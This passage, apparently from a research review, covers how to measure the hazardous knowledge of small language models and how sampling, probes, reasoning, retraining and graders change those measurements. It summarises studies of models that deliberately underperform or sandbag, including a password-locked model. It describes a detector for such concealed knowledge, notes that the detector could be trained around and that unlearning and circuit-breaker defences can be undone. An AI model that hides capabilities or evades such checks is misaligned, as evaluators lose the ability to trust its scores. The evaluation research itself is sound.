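| English | 12% |
| Russian | 34% |
| Arabic | 35% |
| Swahili | 39% |
| Bengali | 50% |

The model failed few questions in both formats. When it could select the correct answer but not produce it, the first token of that answer had a median rank of 3.5. The median rank was 17 on questions that the original model had already failed. If the correct token drops from first place to third or fourth, the greedy answer changes, but the multiple-choice score is affected only if a token now ranked above it begins a listed option.

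One question was when the Azores were discovered. The original model wrote "Around 1427". The pruned model wrote "the 15th century", and the first token of the correct answer ranked third. The second answer is vaguer but not false. The scoring program looked for the reference answer in the model's text, so some of the answers it counted as failures may be true but less precise.

Sampling recovered some of the answers that a pruned model failed to give under greedy decoding. Across nine languages, pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer in ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Of the 560 questions that the pruned model failed under greedy decoding, ten samples recovered 30.2%, and beam search, which keeps several promising partial answers instead of one, recovered 20.2%.

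That leaves about 70% of the failures unrecovered. The recovery rate ranged from 59% in Swahili to 12% in Telugu and Bengali, even though Bengali had the most answers that the model could select but not write. So a user may not get an answer by asking ten times, even when the model can select it.

A worked example in the prompt also helped, cutting the difference between the original and pruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. The example may have made the answer easier to reach, or it may have shown the model what kind of answer to write.

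When the researchers pruned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the 8B and 14B models clearly lost more in written answers than in multiple choice. The smaller ones lost at least as much in multiple choice, so they could no longer pick out many of the answers either. The researchers suggest that pruning destroys information in small models that larger models store more than once. They don't treat this as a general rule, because Phi-3-mini, which is smaller than Qwen3-8B, showed a strong gap. It could select but not write 49.6% of the answers it had previously got right both ways.

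### The answer was in the prompt

These results don't measure free recall. Every prompt contained the source passage, followed by the question and an instruction to answer in a few words, so the model only had to find the answer in the passage and write it down.

The passage also makes the multiple-choice version easy. The wrong options were answers to other questions in the same language, so the correct option was probably often the only one in the passage. Using wrong options spelled more like the correct one lowered the pruned model's accuracy only from 86.8% to 82.1%. But those options also came from other questions, so a model could still have matched the right one to the passage.

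*The Benchmark Illusion* shows that a correct answer can drop below first place while a multiple-choice score stays almost the same. It doesn't show that this happens to facts stored in a model's weights. Testing that would require the model to answer without the passage.

### Correct answers absent from 1,000 samples

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B without source passages. About 1,700 questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used a language model to mark them.

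They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. If $C$ is the set of correct answers to a question, $W$ the set of wrong ones, and $S$ a method of scoring answers, then the model's knowledge of that fact is

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (c,w) \text{ with } S(c) > S(w)}{|C|\,|W|}.$$

$K$ equals 1 when every correct answer outranks every wrong one. Because $K$ depends on the scoring method, the same model can have one value based on its outputs and another based on its activations. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as the amount by which the activation-based value exceeds the output-based one.

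Three scores were based on the model's outputs: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability corrected for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer true when asked. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions to tell correct answers from wrong ones by the model's activations.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" 1.2%, and "Volvo Buses" almost none. Pairing the two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma was more likely to write the correct answer than the wrong one in only three of them. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight, although "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

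The probe ranked answers better than any output-based score for every model and type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asking the model whether an answer was true worked better than either measure of how likely it was to write that answer. So the models could often tell whether an answer was true even when they were unlikely to write it.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. The researchers added the correct answer to the list and had the probe score it too. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never written it. The figure fell to 7.2% when they also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

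After 1,000 failures, the chance of a correct answer is at most about 0.3% per sample, with 95% confidence, by the calculation used earlier for a free-recall score of zero. No ordinary user would get the answer by repeating the question. The probe didn't produce it either, since the researchers had to supply it, so the result is an extreme case of recognition without recall, measured inside the model.

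The probe may also respond to features other than truth. Its correct training examples were greedy answers, while its wrong ones were sampled at high temperature, which makes unlikely text more common, so it could have learned partly to give typical-looking answers higher scores. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the added answer had to score higher than every wrong answer, including the typical-looking ones.

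All three models are near the top of the small range. The experiment doesn't show how much hidden knowledge a phone-sized model has.

### Supplying the first token of the answer

If a model often fails because it starts with the wrong token, giving it the right one should help. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested this on 16 instruction-tuned models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They placed the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's reply and let greedy decoding continue. The questions came from three English general-knowledge datasets. The main results exclude one-token answers, since the cue would be the whole answer.

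In the Gemma 3 family, the results by size were as follows. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Model | Questions wrong without the cue | Share of errors corrected | Corrected errors as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 94% | 22% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 80% | 33% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57% | 41% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33% | 45% | 15% |

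The smallest Gemma models benefit from a smaller share of their errors, but they make so many errors that the cue still fixes a lot of questions. The Llama models don't follow the same pattern. The cue corrected 44% of errors at one billion parameters and 47% at 70 billion. (It can also spoil answers that were right without it. This happened to 37% of the smallest Gemma model's few correct answers and 5% of the largest's.)

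A model that corrects an error after a cue may not have known the fact. Someone told that the 1900 Olympics took place in a city beginning with P could guess Paris. Sok and colleagues found that the cue fixed about two-thirds of errors when the correct first token had ranked second to fifth, and up to a third of errors when it had ranked below the top thousand. Some of the corrections in the lower-ranked group were probably informed guesses.

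To separate knowledge from guessing, researchers gave four models the same question with two different starts to the answer. One start was correct, and the other came from a wrong answer of the same type, such as another city, and had a similar probability. They used only questions for which the correct start was not among the model's own likely choices. The models continued the correct start with more confidence in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. This is the result expected if they recognised the correct start in a fifth to a third of cases and guessed in the rest. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, so how often the smallest models guess is unknown.

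Sok and colleagues also tried to find the right start without knowing the answer. They had Llama 3.1 8B continue from each of 36 possible first characters and kept the continuation that the model scored highest. For two-thirds of the questions, at least one continuation was correct. But the search helped only about as much as beam search, because the model usually scored its own wrong start higher than the right one.

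### Training a model to recall more

People who have a model's weights can also train it to recall better. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many questions and makes the rewarded attempts more probable. The researchers rewarded correct short answers to general-knowledge questions and allowed no written reasoning. Before testing, they removed every question about a fact in the training set, so the training couldn't simply have taught the models the tested facts.

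On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, OLMo 2 7B from 22.8% to 36.9%, and Qwen2.5 7B from 21.4% to 34.1%. The average relative gain across three question sets was about 27%. Training on one of those sets also raised scores on the others.

Yang and colleagues looked at which errors the training repaired. Before training, they sampled 128 answers to each Natural Questions item and counted the correct ones. The repair rate rose steeply with that count, as these three groups show.

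| Correct answers in 128 samples before training | Errors repaired by training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | About 52% |
| 65 or more | About 84% |

After training, one or two samples found about as many correct answers as 16 or 32 had before. With 256 samples, the trained and untrained models found nearly the same number. Most of the answers that training brought out could therefore already be found by sampling the untrained model hundreds of times. The repairs in the first row show that 128 failures don't prove the model lacks a fact.

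Some of the improvement may come from clearer wording. A language model graded the answers, and Yang and colleagues compared its marks with human ones on 200 of them. The grader never accepted an answer that the humans rejected, but it wrongly rejected 11% of answers from before training and 5% from after. If those answers were typical, about six points of the measured gains could come from the grader rejecting fewer correct answers. The gains on Natural Questions were 13 to 16 points, so a real improvement would remain.

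Larger models gained about as much. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 improved by 13 points at seven billion parameters (the smallest size tested), 17 at 14 billion, 14 at 32 billion and 15 at 72 billion. The training failed on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, because correct answers were too rare to reward. The three smaller models started below 6% on it. Phone-sized models may have the same problem with specialised facts, since they get few of them right to begin with.

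For a model with open weights, a free-recall score therefore measures what the released version can recall, not what retrained copies could. No one has published a comparable experiment on hazardous facts.

### What written reasoning adds

Reasoning before answering can also make facts easier to reach, without any change to the weights. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, drawing up to 100 answers per question in each mode. The models gave more correct answers with reasoning on at every number of samples, and on one question set reasoning nearly doubled Qwen's pass@$k$ at some values of $k$. Questions that needed several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones, so the gain probably came from better recall.

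Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one question set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Lengthening the filler helped only up to a point, and it never matched real reasoning.

The rest of the benefit comes from related facts that the model writes while reasoning. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the researchers put the list, without the tenth king, in the prompt.

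Invented facts, by contrast, make a correct final answer less likely. On the first question set, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was correct and 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of that difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but some of it remained in comparisons between attempts at the same question.

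The weakest of the three models gained most from reasoning, but that doesn't show that a phone-sized model would gain even more. The smallest model tested has 32 billion parameters, and the researchers measured gains relative to each model's score without reasoning, which makes gains from a low score look large. Calderon and colleagues found that the smallest model gained least among the Gemma 3 models in WikiProfile, none of which had special training in reasoning. Small models also know fewer related facts, so they may have less to build on and may invent more.

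*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares four models trained to reason, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and finds that they don't do their best reasoning for recall unless prompted. Further training improved that reasoning. A recall test run with default settings may therefore underestimate what even a reasoning model knows.

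### Low perplexity on toxic compounds

Some audits skip the written answer and look at how predictable a model finds a text. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Low values indicate familiar or regular text.

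*Is My Language Model a Biohazard?* reports the perplexity of twelve open-weight models on 2,000 chemical structures. Half of the structures were of toxic compounds, defined as those in the "Health Hazard" class of the international labelling system. Every model had lower perplexity on the toxic compounds, which the paper describes as a bias in the models' core knowledge and a security risk.

The measurement suggests only that the models are familiar with the structures. The tester supplies the whole structure, so the model never has to produce it or link it to a name, a use or a danger. Toxic compounds may simply appear more often in regulations and safety documents, or have more regular structures. The hazard class is also broad, and its symbol appears on ordinary products such as petrol and white spirit. A free-recall test would be needed to show whether the models can say anything useful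 about the structures.

### Telling concealed knowledge from missing knowledge

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) presents a method for detecting answers that a model knows but withholds. It adapts a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. The model receives a multiple-choice question, and the method reads the model's activations at the last token of each option. Using questions the model answers honestly, Dingeto calculates the average difference between the correct option's activations and those of the other options. On new questions, the option whose activations lie furthest in the direction of that difference counts as the one the model recognises.

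Dingeto instructed eight models from five families to give wrong answers and tested whether a method could still identify the correct option. It did so 70% to 87% of the time, but only 28% to 40% of the time on questions whose answers the models lacked, close to the 25% expected by chance. The method also worked on models trained to underperform. For one that answers properly only when given a password, it identified the correct option 93% of the time.

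By contrast, when Dingeto unlearned Gemma 2 9B using the method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, recognition fell from 85% to 39%, about the level for unknown questions. In an unlearned version of Zephyr-7B, recognition in biology fell from 91% to 46%. That is somewhat above the level for unknown questions, so a little knowledge may have survived, which would fit the model's above-chance WMDP score after unlearning.

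Dingeto's method helps with deliberate underperformance, one possible cause of a score near chance. But it measures recognition, and a model that recognises an answer and tries to give it may still fail, as *Inside-Out* showed with probes. It also can't distinguish erased facts from facts the model never learned. Dingeto acknowledges that light retraining can restore some unlearned knowledge, and that a developer could train a model to defeat the test.

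The method needs candidate answers too. For questions without options, Dingeto collected candidates from the model's own samples. On a model trained to underperform, the method picked the correct candidate 74% of the time, slightly better than the 68% for a comparison that used only the text of the answers. The method can't pick an answer that never appears in the samples.

### Which measurements bound what a model can produce

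Only tests in which the model writes its own answers set bounds on what it can produce. A greedy score is a minimum, since the model did give those answers. Pass@$k$ gives a higher minimum for what is within reach. It is also the highest average score people can get from $k$ samples with the same prompt and settings, even if they always pick the right sample.

That maximum doesn't carry over to other conditions, because worked examples, reasoning or retraining can bring out answers that earlier samples missed. A developer who wants a cautious estimate for a small open-weight model should therefore sample many times, with and without reasoning, and repeat the test after briefly training the model on harmless questions.

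Multiple-choice scores, first-token cues and probes all depend on someone supplying all or part of the answer. They can show that a low recall score may understate a model's knowledge and that further testing is worthwhile. They aren't strict upper limits on that knowledge, because a model can write an answer correctly and still choose the wrong option when the format is misleading.

### Picking the right answer out of many

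Pass@$k$ counts a question as solved if any sample is correct, and the grader finds that sample by comparing it with the answer key. A user has no key. *Inside-Out* includes a direct comparison of ways to choose among the 1,000 samples, averaged over its three models:

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 13.3% |
| The most frequent answer | 22.0% |
| The answer the model finds most probable | 22.3% |
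| The answer the probe scores highest | 23.7% |
| With the answer key | 44.3% |

A single greedy answer was right 21.2% of the time. Drawing 1,000 samples roughly doubled the number of questions with at least one correct answer, but almost none of that gain was usable without the answer key. Even the probe, which needs the model's activations and a set of marked answers to train on, added only 2.5 points.

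Taking the most frequent answer fails when the model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one. In the ore example, 100 samples would contain about 20 of "alumina" and four of "bauxite". Drawing more samples would only make "alumina" more certain to come out ahead. Yang and colleagues likewise found that a vote among 32 samples barely improved on one greedy answer.

A user who can check answers is more likely to find the right one among several candidates. Someone who asks for a short program can run each version and keep the one that works. An expert can often discard implausible answers quickly. Where checking requires a long experiment, every wrong candidate uses up time and materials, and a list with one right answer in 25 may be of little use. Someone who could look the answer up has less need of the model. A novice with no way to check would probably take the most common answer,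 which for these three models was right 22% of the time.

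## From single facts to a correct technical answer

Most of the answers discussed so far are a single name, date or number. A user with a technical task needs many such details at once. A bread recipe, for example, has to give the right amounts of flour, water, yeast and salt, the right times and temperatures, and the steps in an order that works. Ten times too much salt, or an invented step that kills the yeast, makes the recipe useless even if every other detail is right.

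### How errors multiply

Suppose an answer needs $n$ details and the model gets detail $i$ right with probability $p_i$. If the errors are independent, the probability of a flawless answer is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

If a model gets each detail right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten details in an answer right $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the time. At 50% per detail, that falls to about 0.1%. A drop from 90% to 80% per detail would look modest on a test of single facts, but it cuts the share of flawless answers from 35% to 11%. A small model that is slightly behind a larger one on short questions could therefore be far behind on long answers.

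Assuming independence is unrealistic, though, because the details of one procedure tend to appear in the same documents, so a model that has learned one has probably learned others. Suppose a model gets 98% of details right on familiar tasks and 82% on unfamiliar ones, with equal numbers of each. Its average is still 90%, but it writes flawless answers to 82% of the familiar tasks and 14% of the unfamiliar ones, or 48% overall, compared with 35% under independence. If every answer were either entirely right or entirely wrong, the figure would be 90%.

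So for a given accuracy per detail, the formula usually underestimates how often answers are flawless. But it can overestimate this if the 0.9 comes from a test of short questions. A short question specifies which detail to supply, while a long answer also requires the model to work out which details matter, put them in order and add nothing false. An early mistake can also lead to later ones. The model's accuracy per detail may therefore be well below 0.9 in a long answer.

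Some multiple-choice tests already include this compounding. Reflection AI gave Beam the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, in which each question has several statements and a model scores only if it selects every correct one and no incorrect ones. Beam got 61% of the 100 questions right. If each question had seven statements and errors were independent, that score would require about 93% accuracy on each statement. Beam still only had to judge statements that someone else had written.

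### Choosing a correction and writing one

Amazon tested Nova Premier, its most capable model in 2025, in both formats. ProtocolQA has 108 questions about laboratory procedures that contain a deliberate error, and the model picks the correction from a list. BioLP-bench also requires the model to find and correct mistakes in procedures, but in its own words. It has 800 samples based on 11 procedures, and another language model grades the answers. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* compares the results with those of an earlier model, Nova Pro.

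| Test | Format | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | Multiple choice | 82% | 84% |
| ProtocolQA | Multiple choice | 34% | 48% |
| BioLP-bench | Written answer | 10% | 23% |

Having to write the correction seems to halve Nova Premier's score, but guessing could account for much of the difference. If the ProtocolQA questions had four options, the guess-corrected scores would be 12% for Nova Pro and 31% for Nova Premier, not far above the written scores. The written test also uses different questions from ProtocolQA. The largest fall for both models is between WMDP and ProtocolQA, which are both multiple choice, so knowing facts about biology evidently isn't enough to see what is wrong with a procedure.

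Amazon also had an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, send Nova Premier 120 requests about biology. Three experts scored each reply from 0 to 10 without seeing one another's marks or the model's name. The 78 direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness. A multiple-choice test can't detect such omissions because each option is already complete.

The cybersecurity results show a similar gap. Amazon used forty public capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. A partial solution earns nothing. Nova Premier did clearly better than Nova Pro on questions about security, but not on the challenges. In one puzzle about a damaged encryption key, Nova Premier described a correct plan but never carried out the arithmetic. Not all of the failures show a lack of ability, since content filters blocked at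 least one solution before the model finished it.

### Laboratory safety questions

Nova Premier is not a small model, but *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested small models, among others, on whether they can recognise dangers in a laboratory. This knowledge is protective, but it concerns the same kinds of chemicals, microbes and equipment as hazardous knowledge does. The benchmark has 765 multiple-choice questions, 632 of them without images, and 3,128 open-ended tasks based on 404 invented scenarios. In some tasks the model lists the hazards in a scenario, and in the others it predicts what would follow from an unsafe action.

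Three of the text models have seven or eight billion parameters. Their multiple-choice scores appear below with those of a larger model. "Hard" questions require college-level or specialised knowledge.

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 35.9% | 36.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.1% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.8% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.7% | 77.9% |

OpenAI's o3-mini graded each open-ended answer by the share of points in a reference answer that it covered. The best scores were 67.9% on hazards and 85.9% on consequences, compared with 86.6% on multiple choice. Larger models did not consistently do better on the open-ended tasks.

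When 15 text models had to name the most common hazards in a scenario, the lowest score was 66.6%. One of the models was Vicuna 7B, whose multiple-choice score was not far above chance. A weak model can apparently list obvious dangers even if it can't choose between four plausible options. Naming the ways people might misuse equipment was harder, and several models scored below 50%.

A model also scores higher when it is graded on the share of points it covers than when it is graded on complete answers. If a scenario had three reference points and a model had an independent 68% chance of covering each, it would cover all three only 31% of the time.

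Zhou and colleagues greatly improved Llama 3 8B by training it on half of the benchmark's scenario questions. On the other half, it nearly matched DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, at identifying hazards. GPT-4o had written the training answers from the reference points, so the model may have learned what kind of list scores well, or it may have learned about safety.

### Written tests of hazardous subjects

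World-Class Biology, released in February 2026 by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is closer to hazardous knowledge. Models write their own answers to 96 questions about research scenarios. For each question, experts wrote a rubric that lists the content an answer must include and the scientific errors that count against it. When Reflection AI ran the test, three language models marked each answer by majority vote. Beam scored 37.9%, compared with a mean of less than 14% for biologists with PhDs.

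Reflection AI compared 13 models, none known to have fewer than ten billion parameters. No one appears to have published results for small models on a written test of hazardous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity in 2026.

The nearest evidence is from harmless subjects with short answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares 850 answers to questions about the day's news with and without multiple-choice options. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 70% to 71% without them. The drop was largest for GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, at 22%, and smallest for Gemini 3 Pro, at 11%. This fits the pattern in the public-health test. However, OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o-mini's size, and naming a fact from the news is much easier than explaining a procedure.

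### Refusals and strict marking

An open-ended score can underestimate a model's knowledge when the model declines to answer. Nova Premier refused 17% of the Nemesys requests outright and partly deflected another 18%. If a grader had counted those replies as wrong, the model could not have scored above 65%, however much it knew.

Reflection AI handled this by having a separate model identify refusals in World-Class Biology, whether or not the answer was correct. Beam refused 4.9% of the time, and excluding those replies raised its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8%. Reflection AI notes that the second figure also has a weakness, because each model refuses different questions. A model that refused mainly the hardest ones would look better than it is. Reporting both figures and the refusal rate lets readers judge how much refusals could affect the score.

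Strict reference answers also lower scores because they can exclude correct answers that are unexpected or less precise. A rubric helps because an answer can meet its requirements in any wording. Testers can also have people re-mark a sample of answers, as Yang and colleagues did.

World-Class Biology gives no credit for an answer cut off by the token limit, so a model that reasons at length could fail a question it was able to answer. Reflection AI allowed up to 65,536 tokens per call to make this less likely.

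### Lenient graders and fluent errors

Long answers can push scores up. In *LabSafety Bench*, GPT-4o-mini came first at identifying hazards partly because it listed more of them, which gave it more chances to match the reference. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini overtook it. The scoring method gives credit for each point covered and deducts nothing for false ones, so a recipe marked this way could score 100% even if it included the yeast-killing step. The World-Class Biology rubrics are stricter because they also list errors.

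Graders sometimes accept fluent text that is wrong, and this distorts small models' scores most. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, and the grader accepts a share $a$ of its correct answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones, the reported score is

$$o = ap + b(1-p).$$

Take a grader that accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. A large model with a true accuracy of 60% gets a reported score of 59%. A small model with a true accuracy of 5% gets 9.5%, almost twice what it deserves, because nearly all its answers are wrong and each gives the grader another chance to slip. Testers who know $a$ and $b$ can correct the score:

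$$p = \frac{o-b}{a-b}.$$

To find $a$ and $b$, people have to mark a sample of the same answers. Zhou and colleagues checked more than 200 of o3-mini's judgments and found no mistakes. By the calculation used earlier for a score of zero, this puts its error rate below about 1.5%, provided the sample was typical. (o3-mini was also one of the models it graded.)

Another check is to see whether several graders agree. In the news comparison, three graders produced scores within one point of each other. But in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, changing the grader moved scores for the same written answers by up to 14.7 points. Even when the graders' ratings were converted to right-or-wrong marks, the difference was as large as 11.9 points. Graders probably agree more on short facts because there is less to interpret. Long technical answers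 are probably more like the video questions, so a ten-point difference between two models may mean little if different graders marked their answers.

A program can replace the grader for calculations. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a test in which models write code, and a program runs it and checks the result. The same models also answered the problems as multiple choice. When a model's code gave a result that was far off, the model often reached the same wrong value in multiple choice and then picked the nearest option. In the clearest cases, it wrote that its value was not on the list. The test used frontier models, but a small model could get credit for wrong work in the same way.

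### When the user supplies the text

A model that can't recall a fact may still be able to use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with the models they had trained on filtered and unfiltered data. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone with the abstract. Each model answered them with and without the abstract in the prompt.

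The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so leaving the facts out of their training had not removed their ability to find a fact in a passage and match it to an option. A near-zero score in free recall is therefore not an upper bound on what a small model can do with documents.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Models with this protection resisted answering correctly even when given the abstract. But none of the defences worked once the models had been trained on relevant scientific papers and were then given the abstract.

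This test is an easy case for the model, because it received exactly the right passage and only had to select an answer. A full technical account might require the model to find details in several documents that conflict or use different terms. When Zhou and colleagues used a program to look up two safety-manual passages for each question, most models' accuracy fell, perhaps because the extra text distracted them. Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B gained little or did worse, and often seemed to follow instructions less well. Short hints on the topic, averaging 139 tokens, did help the smaller models.

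The user also needs the documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could use it without the model, so the model probably adds little in such cases. The model might still help a user who has a paper but can't understand it. Their test doesn't measure this kind of help, since anyone could answer its questions by reading the abstract.

### From answers to laboratory work

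The user also has to be able to apply a correct answer. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus. Ten worked with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, another large open model. An expert marked the plans against 14 weighted requirements, and a fifth of the score depended on how far a plan got through the necessary stages in order. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, although both models beat expert biologists on Reflection AI's multiple-choice tests. The trial was too small to show much about which model helped more.

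A much larger trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), tested practical work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks that resemble parts of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models, and no one had human guidance during the tasks. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so blocking by classifiers can't explain the result.

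Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that four people with the models completed the core tasks, compared with five in the control group. The models provided no significant benefit, but with nine successes among 153 people, the trial can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% margin on the difference is roughly seven or eight percentage points.

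The result could mean that the participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire through laboratory work, or that the models gave them bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations and also found frequent incorrect advice. They conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, and report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

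Better models will remove the main obstacle if it was bad advice, but they may not if it was a lack of practical skill. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because they believe the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills. The trial can't show which obstacle mattered more, because its participants faced both at once.

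It also does not isolate small models. A small model that recalls fewer facts would probably have given worse advice than the leading models of mid-2025, and a novice would have been no better able to notice the errors. But a small model from late 2026 may be more accurate than one from 2025, and its user may have documents to give it. Testing this would require a trial in which some participants use only a small model, and none appears to have taken place.
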